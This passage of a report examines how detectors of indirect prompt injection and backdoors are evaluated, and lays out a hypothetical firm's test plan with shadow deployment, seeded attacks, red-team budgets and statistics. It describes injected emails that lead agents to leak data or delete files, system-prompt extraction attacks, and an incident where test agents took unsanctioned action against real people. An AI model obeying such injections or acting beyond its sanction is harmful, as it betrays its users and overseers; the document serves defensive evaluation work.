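Web scans and browser agents have found thousands of real indirect prompt injections, so a shortage of examples no longer explains why detection methods for these attacks are rarely tested under real conditions. The shortage is still a serious problem for backdoors, where researchers make nearly all the examples themselves.

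### Disagreement about attackers and metrics

Researchers and practitioners often focus on different attacks. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, most attack research concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks with the way organisations use AI. They note that researchers often study models in isolation, but in practice models are part of larger systems.

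Many academic attacks rely on gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect a model's output. The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* refers to these calculations. At a research seminar in July 2022, several people from industry said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues' study of the commercial phishing detector described earlier supports that view. Most of the pages that confused the detector were simply unlike its training data, and the attackers' tricks that the researchers identified had been known for decades.

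This evidence does not rule out sophisticated attacks. The researchers closely examined only a small sample of pages that one detector could not classify confidently, so they would have missed any attacks that it confidently accepted as harmless. In their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". An attacker may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who tries random changes and keeps the best.

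Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. That is reasonable if the designer states the limit clearly.

Researchers also report different metrics. Among the backdoor papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, about 65% of those from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences gave an attack success rate. Only 48% and 39%, respectively, gave the model's accuracy on clean inputs with the defence in place. Readers therefore often can't tell whether a defence stopped attacks by making the model useless.

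*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar omission in research on agents, where most published evaluations leave out the false-positive rate.

### The cost of skilled attackers

Nasr and colleagues call adaptive testing of language-model defences "strictly worse" than it was for image defences a decade ago, because many researchers reuse a fixed set of known attacks. They want thorough evaluations to include human attackers as well as software, which makes testing more expensive.

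People spent 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's final classifier system, which can be used to roughly estimate the work a comparison would take. If each of ten detectors needed as many hours, the total would be 17,360, or nearly nine years of full-time work for one person. Testers could reuse some methods across detectors, but an attack adapted to one may not work against another.

Researchers rarely measure this labour. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included the cost of human work.

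The number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Counting only queries would make the winner's attack look easier, even though it may have taken the team more time.

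Automated attackers are reducing the effort that testing takes. Deep and colleagues built one that sent more than 20,000 attacks, which would have been a huge task for people. But people still succeeded in some cases where the software used by Nasr and colleagues failed.

### Models that change before a study appears

A company can change a model without changing its name. Evertz and colleagues ran the same 16 types of attack against two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, trying to make the model reveal a secret from its instructions. The attacks succeeded in 4.6% of attempts on one version and 16.1% on the other. Success rates differed much less for other models, such as GPT-4o, where they stayed between 0.1% and 1.0%.

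A detector built on such a model can change too. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a detector of hateful posts whose designers had identified its model only as GPT-4. It caught 82% of hateful posts with one version of GPT-4 and 41% with another, although its precision rose from 87% to 96%. An operator who relied on the published result could unknowingly miss three times as many hateful posts. Anyone who uses a language model to detect prompt injections faces the same risk.

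Of the papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed, 74% did not always identify the exact model, and none of these discussed the omission. Other researchers who get a different result therefore can't tell whether it comes from a mistake, a better attack or an updated model.

Developers continuously retrain some systems on new data. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against such systems. If so, testing a frozen copy could exaggerate the danger. Retraining can also increase the danger, as happened when attackers fed misleading mail to Gmail's spam filter.

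### What researchers get rewarded for

Zhang argues that academic publishing rewards attacks more than defences. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one system under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work against many attacks without harming ordinary use. Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers cited in 16 literature reviews, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. At security conferences and journals, the ratio was 2.1 to 1.

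This is only weak evidence about incentives. Several of the reviews covered a particular kind of attack, so they cited more attacks. At major machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, defence papers outnumbered attack papers. Zhang also compared the number of attacks with the number of defences, which does not measure whether researchers prefer inventing methods to comparing them.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) has more direct evidence on that point. It covers 39 papers on making it safer for AI agents to run code. They include five designs for isolating agents and six for controlling what agents can access, but relatively little work that compares such methods. These papers are about prevention, but an operator choosing between detectors also has few comparisons to use.

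The review of network intrusion detection complicates this explanation. It initially found 936 publications but excluded 703 because they applied existing methods without relevant changes, so researchers in that field can evidently publish papers without a new method. But a review that accepts only novel methods may also exclude useful replications and comparisons, which gives researchers less reason to write them.

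### Which causes could change

Some obstacles would remain even if everyone cooperated. Attackers will keep changing their methods, operators must protect private data, and no one can count attacks that leave no trace. The table separates these obstacles from those that particular organisations could reduce.

| Cause | What will probably remain | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Private traffic | Operators can't publish users' raw prompts | Vendors could test outside detectors on their own traffic |
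| Closed products | Some details would help attackers | Vendors could offer researchers access and permit publication |
| Few confirmed attacks | Some victims never notice | Regulators could require incident reports |
| Different threat models and metrics | Operators face different attackers | Journals could require a stated attacker and false-positive rate |
| Cost of skilled attackers | Thorough attacks take time | Funders could pay for shared testing teams |
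| Changing models | Developers must update their systems | Vendors could keep old versions available for tests |
| Publication rewards | New methods will attract attention | Journals and funders could support comparisons |

Better reporting would be among the easiest improvements. Arp and colleagues surveyed 135 researchers whose papers they had reviewed, and 49 replied. Of those, 92% agreed that security papers often rely on laboratory tests alone. Among respondents, 62% said that two of the ten errors, poor performance measures and badly chosen settings, were easy to avoid, and 46% said the same of ignoring the base rate. They thought the remaining errors would take more effort to avoid. Those who replied may have been more concerned about the problem than those who did not, but their answers suggest that journals could demand better metrics now, while realistic data will take more money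 and cooperation.

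## Evaluation designs that could show which detectors work

A single operator can run most of the missing tests on its own traffic, without waiting for journals and vendors to change. The following example, including all its results, is hypothetical. A firm of 2,000 people uses an AI agent to summarise email, search company files and send replies. The agent reads 20,000 emails from outside the firm each day, and its model runs on the firm's own servers. The firm wants to choose between three detectors of indirect prompt injection: a small text classifier, a linear probe on the model's activations, and a larger language model acting as a judge.

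### What to decide before the test

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. The institute wrote this for safeguards against misuse by a model's own users, but it applies equally to injections. For the firm, the attacker is an outsider who can send any number of emails, knows which detector is in use and can practise on a similar agent, but can't see the firm's model or the detector's scores. The harm to prevent is the agent sending company information to an outsider or deleting files, so an email that only makes the agent write its summary in verse doesn't count.

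Evaluations need to report a separate attack success rate for each harm. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests from early 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI attacked an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five injected tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between tasks. The agent often ran a malicious script but rarely carried out the large data theft, which would have done far more damage than a harmless email.

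The firm next decides how many false alarms it can tolerate. It can spare someone for 100 minutes a day, and each alarm takes five minutes to check, so the limit is 20 false alarms a day, or 0.1% of emails. A limit this strict is necessary when attacks are rare. The firm also sets a minimum recall, because a detector can meet any false-positive limit by flagging almost nothing. Shire and Kim excluded thresholds with a recall below 50% for this reason.

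The thresholds should be set on different emails from those used in the test, because setting them on the test data favours the detectors, as in Liu's study. The number of emails also matters. *PVDetector* (2026) set its thresholds for a false-positive rate of at most 1% using 100 harmless queries, so each threshold depended on about one false alarm. A detector that flags one of 100 harmless queries could have an actual false-positive rate of nearly 5%. The type of text may matter as well. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests this by setting thresholds separately on curated prompts and on prompts from real users.

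The firm uses 100,000 of its own older emails and sets each threshold to flag about 0.05% of them, which leaves some margin in case newer mail is different. Someone first has to read the highest-scoring emails and remove any attacks. If one email in 10,000 is an attack, the sample contains about ten, enough to distort a threshold that depends on only 50 flagged emails.

Finally, the firm decides how to count cases that go wrong, such as when a judge times out or refuses to answer. If it chooses the rule after seeing the results, it can pick the one that gives the answer it prefers. For example, Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a statistical method against a 90% target fixed in advance. The method succeeded in 269 of 277 usable runs, or 97%. When he counted the 23 unusable runs as failures, the rate fell to just under 90%, and the study could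 no longer show that the method met the target.

### Matched attack and control emails

The firm starts with the cheapest test, which takes 1,000 harmless emails and adds a planted instruction to a copy of each. As in BrowseSafe++, this pairing stops a detector from scoring well by recognising an email's topic or source. A better control has a legitimate instruction, such as a request to reply by Friday, in the same place in the harmless version. Otherwise a detector could score well by flagging every instruction.

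The tester must check that the agent actually receives the attack, because software may drop part of an email when converting it to plain text. Chen and colleagues checked that each injection survived in all four forms of a web page, and that the clean copy looked harmless in each. These checks removed 30% of the remaining pairs from live browsing. If some clean pages failed because they looked suspicious, the test lost the pages most likely to cause false alarms. If a clean email looks suspicious, the firm should keep it in the test and have a person decide whether it is harmless.

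In this test the judge catches 94% of the attacks, the classifier 90% and the probe 78%. These figures still depend on attacks that somebody already had. The controls also aren't a random sample of the firm's mail, so they can't show how many false alarms to expect in daily use.

### Hidden emails that are newer than the detectors

The classifier may have trained on the same public attacks that the firm planted. To find out, the firm asks an outside evaluator to collect 400 attacks that first appeared after the detectors' training data ended, and to keep them hidden from the vendors. The attacks must also be newer than the training data of the language models inside the probe and the judge. TrojAI showed that an evaluator can run detectors on hidden data without releasing it.

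In July, NIST launched a general service of this kind, called AI Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations can submit private datasets, and developers can submit models for NIST to test on them. NIST acts as a neutral third party and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The first results were for a single model on three tests, which NIST's *FAQs* list as quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. None of these concerns attacks, but a group of companies could propose an email test.

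On the newer attacks, the classifier's recall falls from 90% to 71%, while the judge's falls to 91% and the probe's to 76%. The classifier had probably learned the wording of older attacks. Testing on hidden data prevents such inflated scores and stops vendors from adjusting a detector until it passes.

A recent date doesn't guarantee that an attack is new. Many injections on the web had been there for at least a year when Khodayari and colleagues found them, so the evaluator should compare each attack with older collections. Hidden data also becomes less useful for testing as evaluators publish scores, and a vendor that runs its detector on its own servers receives the test emails when it scores them, so the evaluator needs a fresh set for the next round.

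### Shadow deployment and sample size

The firm next runs all three detectors in shadow deployment on live mail for 30 days, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. The firm's existing protections stay on. Using live mail replaces an artificial mix of emails with the real one, including newsletters, invoices and badly formatted automatic messages.

The number of harmless emails needed depends on the claim the firm wants to make. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless emails. If its actual false-positive rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper end of what is plausible, which is approximately

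*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless emails without a single false alarm. With even one false alarm, it takes about 4,700.

Comparing two detectors takes much more data. Suppose the classifier's false-positive rate is 0.1% and the probe's is 0.05%. If each detector reads a separate sample, the number of emails each one needs is

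*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (called 80% power) of finding one that does. With these rates, *n* is about 47,000, which is so large because each detector makes few errors. In 3,000 emails, the classifier would raise about three false alarms and the probe one or two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

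Both detectors can read the same emails, which usually reduces the work. An email that both flag, or that neither flags, reveals nothing about which has the higher rate, so only the emails on which they disagree matter. If *d* is the share of harmless emails that exactly one detector flags, the number needed is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

If the two detectors never flag the same harmless email, *d* is 0.15% and *n* is again about 47,000, but one set of emails now serves both detectors. If the classifier flags every harmless email that the probe flags, plus an equal number of others, *d* is 0.05% and *n* falls to about 16,000. Overlap reduces *n* because a harmless email that both detectors flag no longer adds noise to the comparison.

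Comparing three detectors takes three pairwise tests, which makes a false difference more likely. The usual correction divides the 5% significance threshold by three and raises the required sample from 47,000 to about 63,000. Repeated emails are a more serious problem. If 500 employees receive the same newsletter, the 500 copies amount to one test case. The firm can count each newsletter once or use a statistical model that allows for similar cases. In its report AI 800-3, NIST recommends such a model for language-model benchmarks and finds that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

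During the month, the agent reads 600,000 emails. People check the flagged ones and find that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.15% of harmless emails, the probe 0.05% and the judge 0.08%. The classifier's threshold was set on older mail and flags too many of the new emails, so the firm raises it and runs the detectors for a second month. The classifier's rate falls to 0.06%, and the other rates stay the same.

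Shadow deployment doesn't show how many attacks a detector misses, and reading a random sample of unflagged emails hardly helps. If a person reads 3,000 unflagged emails and finds no attacks, up to 0.1% of all unflagged emails could still be attacks, which for this firm is as many as 20 a day.

### Seeded test attacks

One way to measure how many attacks a detector misses is to send test attacks deliberately. During the second month, the firm's security team sends 300 of them to volunteers' mailboxes, mixed in with their ordinary mail. Each tries to make the agent do something harmless, such as sending a meaningless code to an address the firm owns. The team knows how many it sent, so it can calculate recall in the live system. The test also reveals practical faults, such as a mail server that strips out attachments before the detector can read them.

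Software engineers have used the same idea to test people. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two experiments by Briand and colleagues in which professionals inspected four documents setting out what a program should do. The experimenters had put between 15 and 29 known defects back into each document, so they could count how many the inspectors missed.

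The judge catches 276 of the 300 test attacks (92%), the probe 225 (75%) and the classifier 204 (68%). With a sample this size, the judge's actual recall on attacks of this kind is probably between 88% and 95%. But the results cover only the kinds of attack the security team thought of. The detectors may also do better than they would against an outside attacker if the team writes in a recognisable style or always uses the same address.

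Test attacks need strict containment because the agent might do something the team did not plan. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which AI agents with open internet access took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The firm should block the test mailboxes from sending anything to outside addresses. It should also list every test attack and delete all the attacks afterwards.

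### Estimating the attacks that both detectors missed

The real attacks that the detectors found can also help estimate how many they missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

Suppose that over the two months the judge finds 60 real attacks and the probe finds 50, including 30 of the same ones. The probe found 30 of the judge's 60, which suggests that it finds half of all attacks. Its 50 would then be half of the total, so

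estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

Together the detectors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different attacks, so they missed an estimated 20. For small numbers, statisticians prefer Chapman's version of the formula,

(60 + 1)(50 + 1)/(30 + 1) − 1,

which gives about 99. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 84 to 115, so the number missed could be anywhere from about four to 35 even if all the method's assumptions hold.

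The estimate also helps check whether the seeded attacks were as hard to detect as real ones. The judge caught 92% of the seeded attacks but only about 60% of the estimated number of real ones, and the probe's recall fell from 75% to 50%. The security team's seeded attacks were therefore probably easier to recognise than the real ones.

The method assumes that finding an attack with one detector makes it no more or less likely that the other will find it. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), which compares ways to count faults that inspectors missed, makes the same assumption. This assumption can easily fail for two prompt-injection detectors, because both are likely to catch blatant attacks and miss subtle ones. Suppose another 40 attacks were hidden in images, which neither detector can read. The three counts would be the same and the estimate would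 still be 100, but the true total would be 140 and the judge's recall only 43%. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the detectors specialise in different attacks, they overlap less and the estimate is too high.

This error is not visible in the result. Theodoro used a version of the method to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of its logs. In one simulation, the logs lost entries at random, and the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When he made losses a fifth more common for actions that one of the records could never show, the interval was barely wider but contained the true number only 19% of the time.

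Adding the classifier as a third source helps a little, because a statistical model with three lists can allow for some pairs of detectors tending to find the same attacks. The model still relies on the assumption that the three don't share a pattern beyond those pairs, which can't be tested with the data.

Adding a source with a different kind of evidence is more useful. In Theodoro's live experiment, the interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs when he combined the activity logs with a record of what the agent had changed, but in only 10 of the same runs without that record. The firm could similarly compare a detector that reads incoming mail with a check for unexpected outgoing messages. The check would find only attacks that produced an outgoing message, but it would not depend on how the attacker worded the email.

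A person should also confirm every attack on both lists, because a false alarm on one list has no match on the other and raises the estimated total. For example, if one list is complete and half the entries on the other are false, the estimate is twice the true total. The firm should match emails by their message identifiers rather than by their effect on the agent, since two different attacks can have the same effect.

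### Attackers with equal budgets

None of the tests so far includes an attacker who responds to the detector. To add one, the firm hires a team to attack a copy of the agent in a sandbox, with each detector in turn and with none. This is the most expensive stage, so the firm leaves it until the thresholds are final. The team gets the same access, working time and number of attempts in every case, and can design different attacks for each detector. The order varies from task to task, so that no detector always faces a team that has already practised on the others.

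In such tests, it is useful to develop attacks on one random set of user tasks and measure their success on another, as CAISI's testers did. Their results showed that the attacks did not depend on details of the first set. The attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. How testers use the sandbox also matters. Chen and colleagues defined the attacker's goal before each test, restored the sandbox to the same state after every attempt, and judged whether the attack worked from the agent's answer and any changes in the sandbox.

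The firm's table gives the share of data-theft tasks in which attackers succeeded within a given number of attempts.

| Detector | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| Classifier | 8% | 35% | 75% | 93% |
| Probe | 10% | 25% | 45% | 70% |
| Judge | 3% | 15% | 60% | 90% |

The judge is best against an attacker who gives up after ten attempts, but the probe is best against one who makes 100. A table with a single column of results would not show this difference. To distinguish 45% from 60% reliably, the firm needs about 170 tasks per detector if each detector gets separate tasks, and may need fewer if all detectors face the same ones.

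An evaluator can't calculate the success rate over repeated attempts from the rate for a single attempt. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose only from 57% to 80%, so some attacks evidently failed far more consistently than others.

Giving attackers the same budget against every detector keeps one from looking strong just because less effort went into attacking it, but a team that knows text classifiers well may still be worse at attacking probes. A better team could raise any number in the table, so each one is a minimum.

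### Randomised rollout

A detector that blocks email changes how people work, which neither shadow deployment nor a sandbox can show. Staff might forward blocked messages to a private account, or stop using the agent. The firm therefore assigns teams at random to four groups. Three groups start with blocking, one using the classifier, one the probe and one the judge, while the fourth keeps only the existing protections until the trial ends.

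Without random assignment, the most enthusiastic teams might volunteer first, and the firm could mistake their habits for an effect of the detector. Randomising whole teams is better than randomising individuals, because colleagues share documents and forward each other's mail, but it requires more data, since people in a team do similar work.

The trial can measure lost work fairly well. If the agent normally fails at 4% of tasks, the firm needs about 6,700 tasks in each group to detect a rise to 5%, and more because results within a team tend to be similar. Measuring prevented harm would take a much larger trial. If an attack succeeds against one mailbox in 1,000 each year and a detector halves that rate, each group would need about 47,000 mailboxes for a year to detect the difference. A firm with 2,000 employees has to estimate prevented harm in the sandbox or join a trial with many other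 firms.

Attackers can also distort the comparison if they find one team's mailboxes well protected and move to another team. The detector will then seem to have prevented attacks that it only diverted.

### Measuring the whole system

The firm can now compare the consequences of each choice. The first row below comes from the sandbox, the second from the rollout and the rest from the second month of shadow deployment.

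| Measure | No detector | Classifier | Probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-theft tasks in which attackers succeed within 100 attempts | 90% | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 96.0% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Added delay per email | – | 0.1 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Computing cost per day | – | $2 | $1 | $40 |
| Time spent on false alarms per day | – | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 80 minutes |

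All three detectors meet the false-positive limit. The firm chooses the probe because it halves the success rate of attackers who can practise on a similar agent, which the firm decided at the start that its attackers could do. A firm that expected only mass mailings of known attacks could reasonably choose the judge. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, each detector's false alarms cost more than its computing, so a lower false-positive rate would save more than a cheaper model. The firm might also want to combine the probe and the judge, but the combination would have its own errors and need its own test.

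The first row counts harm rather than detections because the two can differ. *Beyond AUROC* reports that the labels in two well-known collections of harmful requests did not reliably indicate harm that someone could act on. Its results therefore count detected attack prompts but do not assume that each detection prevented a harmful answer. An agent may also cause harm by mistake when there is no attack, so Biswas ran the same models on clean documents and subtracted the rate at which they still produced the result the attacker wanted. He did not estimate how confidently a detector had missed attacks when there were fewer than ten misses.

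Software can usually detect whether a file left the company, but judging whether a summary misled the user may require a language model, which the evaluator then has to test as well. After a joint exercise in testing agents, UK AISI advised evaluators to define outcomes that don't overlap, test the judging model's instructions on difficult cases, and record more than a pass or a fail.

### Existing proposals

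Public bodies have proposed parts of this procedure, and UK AISI's principles come closest to covering all of it. Under these principles, the developer states the requirements, describes its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Outside organisations should collect some of the evidence or check it. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that uses such evidence to justify releasing a system.

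American guidance is broader but less specific to attacks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft standard for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, but CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of test later. In the same month, CAISI asked the public for advice on the security of AI agents, including how to measure it (Federal Register, 2026). In August, NIST (2026) published a draft framework for designing assessments of AI, including agents, around a particular use.

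International guidance does not address the hardest part of evaluating detectors. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document that excludes adversarial testing of safeguards. The document also excludes tests of agents, which the network says need further methods. Both exclusions apply to an email agent with an attack detector.

Researchers have already developed many of the methods these evaluations need, including matched pairs, measures of attackers' effort and tests at low false-positive rates. Akinrele and Gowda also point to earlier work on classifiers that can decline to decide and pass uncertain cases to a person. If a detector does this, the evaluator should report how many cases it passes on, because a detector can avoid errors by sending most cases to reviewers.

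### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to shadow deployment is privacy, because three detectors must scan everyone's mail and people must then read the flagged messages. The firm can reduce the intrusion by running the detectors on its own servers, limiting who sees flagged mail and publishing only totals. If an outside evaluator needs the text, software can first replace names and account details, as Perplexity did with web pages, but this can change how often a detector raises a false alarm. NIST says it will protect submitted data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. These measures don't entirely solve the problem, because the people who wrote to the firm never agreed to the test.

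Randomised rollout and seeded attacks raise ethical questions too. In a randomised rollout, the comparison group goes without a detector that might have protected it, although it keeps every protection it already had and nobody yet knows which detector works. The firm can also drop the comparison group and test the three detectors only against each other. Either way, it should decide in advance how much harm would end the trial early. Volunteers can agree to receive seeded attacks during the month without knowing when, so that they have consented and the test stays realistic.

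Running the stages in the order given here can save money. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise about 30 false alarms in the first 3,000 emails, so the firm could reject it before paying anyone to attack it. Evaluators can also stop collecting data once the answer is clear. UK AISI has released a tool for this called optstop, which continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. The original plan has to include the stopping rule, because chance will often mislead someone who checks the results every day and stops at the first apparent difference. Skilled attackers remain expensive, but several firms that use the same detectors could share the cost of hiring them.

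An evaluator can publish success rates, budgets and false-positive rates, and give the working attacks only to the vendor. Vendors may object that publishing results would help attackers, but these numbers reveal much less than the attacks do. UK AISI suggests a similar arrangement, in which outside reviewers examine the full justification and the public may see a redacted version. Readers can't check a result that depends on hidden attacks, so they have to trust whoever reviewed them. Keeping a detector's general design secret protects less than it seems to. Nasr and colleagues follow the usual practice in security research of assuming that the attacker already knows the design.

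### A short reporting checklist

A published comparison of detectors should state:

- the attacker's knowledge, access, time and number of attempts, and the harm that counts as success;
- each detector's version, threshold and training cut-off, and the data used to set the threshold;
- the source and dates of the attacks and harmless cases, and how many of each are distinct;
- recall and the false-positive rate with confidence intervals, and precision at the expected base rate;
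- attack success at several levels of effort, with and without the detector, separately for each harm;
- ordinary tasks lost, delay, computing cost and review time;
- how the evaluator looked for missed attacks, and which kinds the search could not have found;
- how the evaluator counted refusals, timeouts and excluded cases, and any change to the plan after testing began;
- who paid for the test, who ran it and who could see the test data beforehand.
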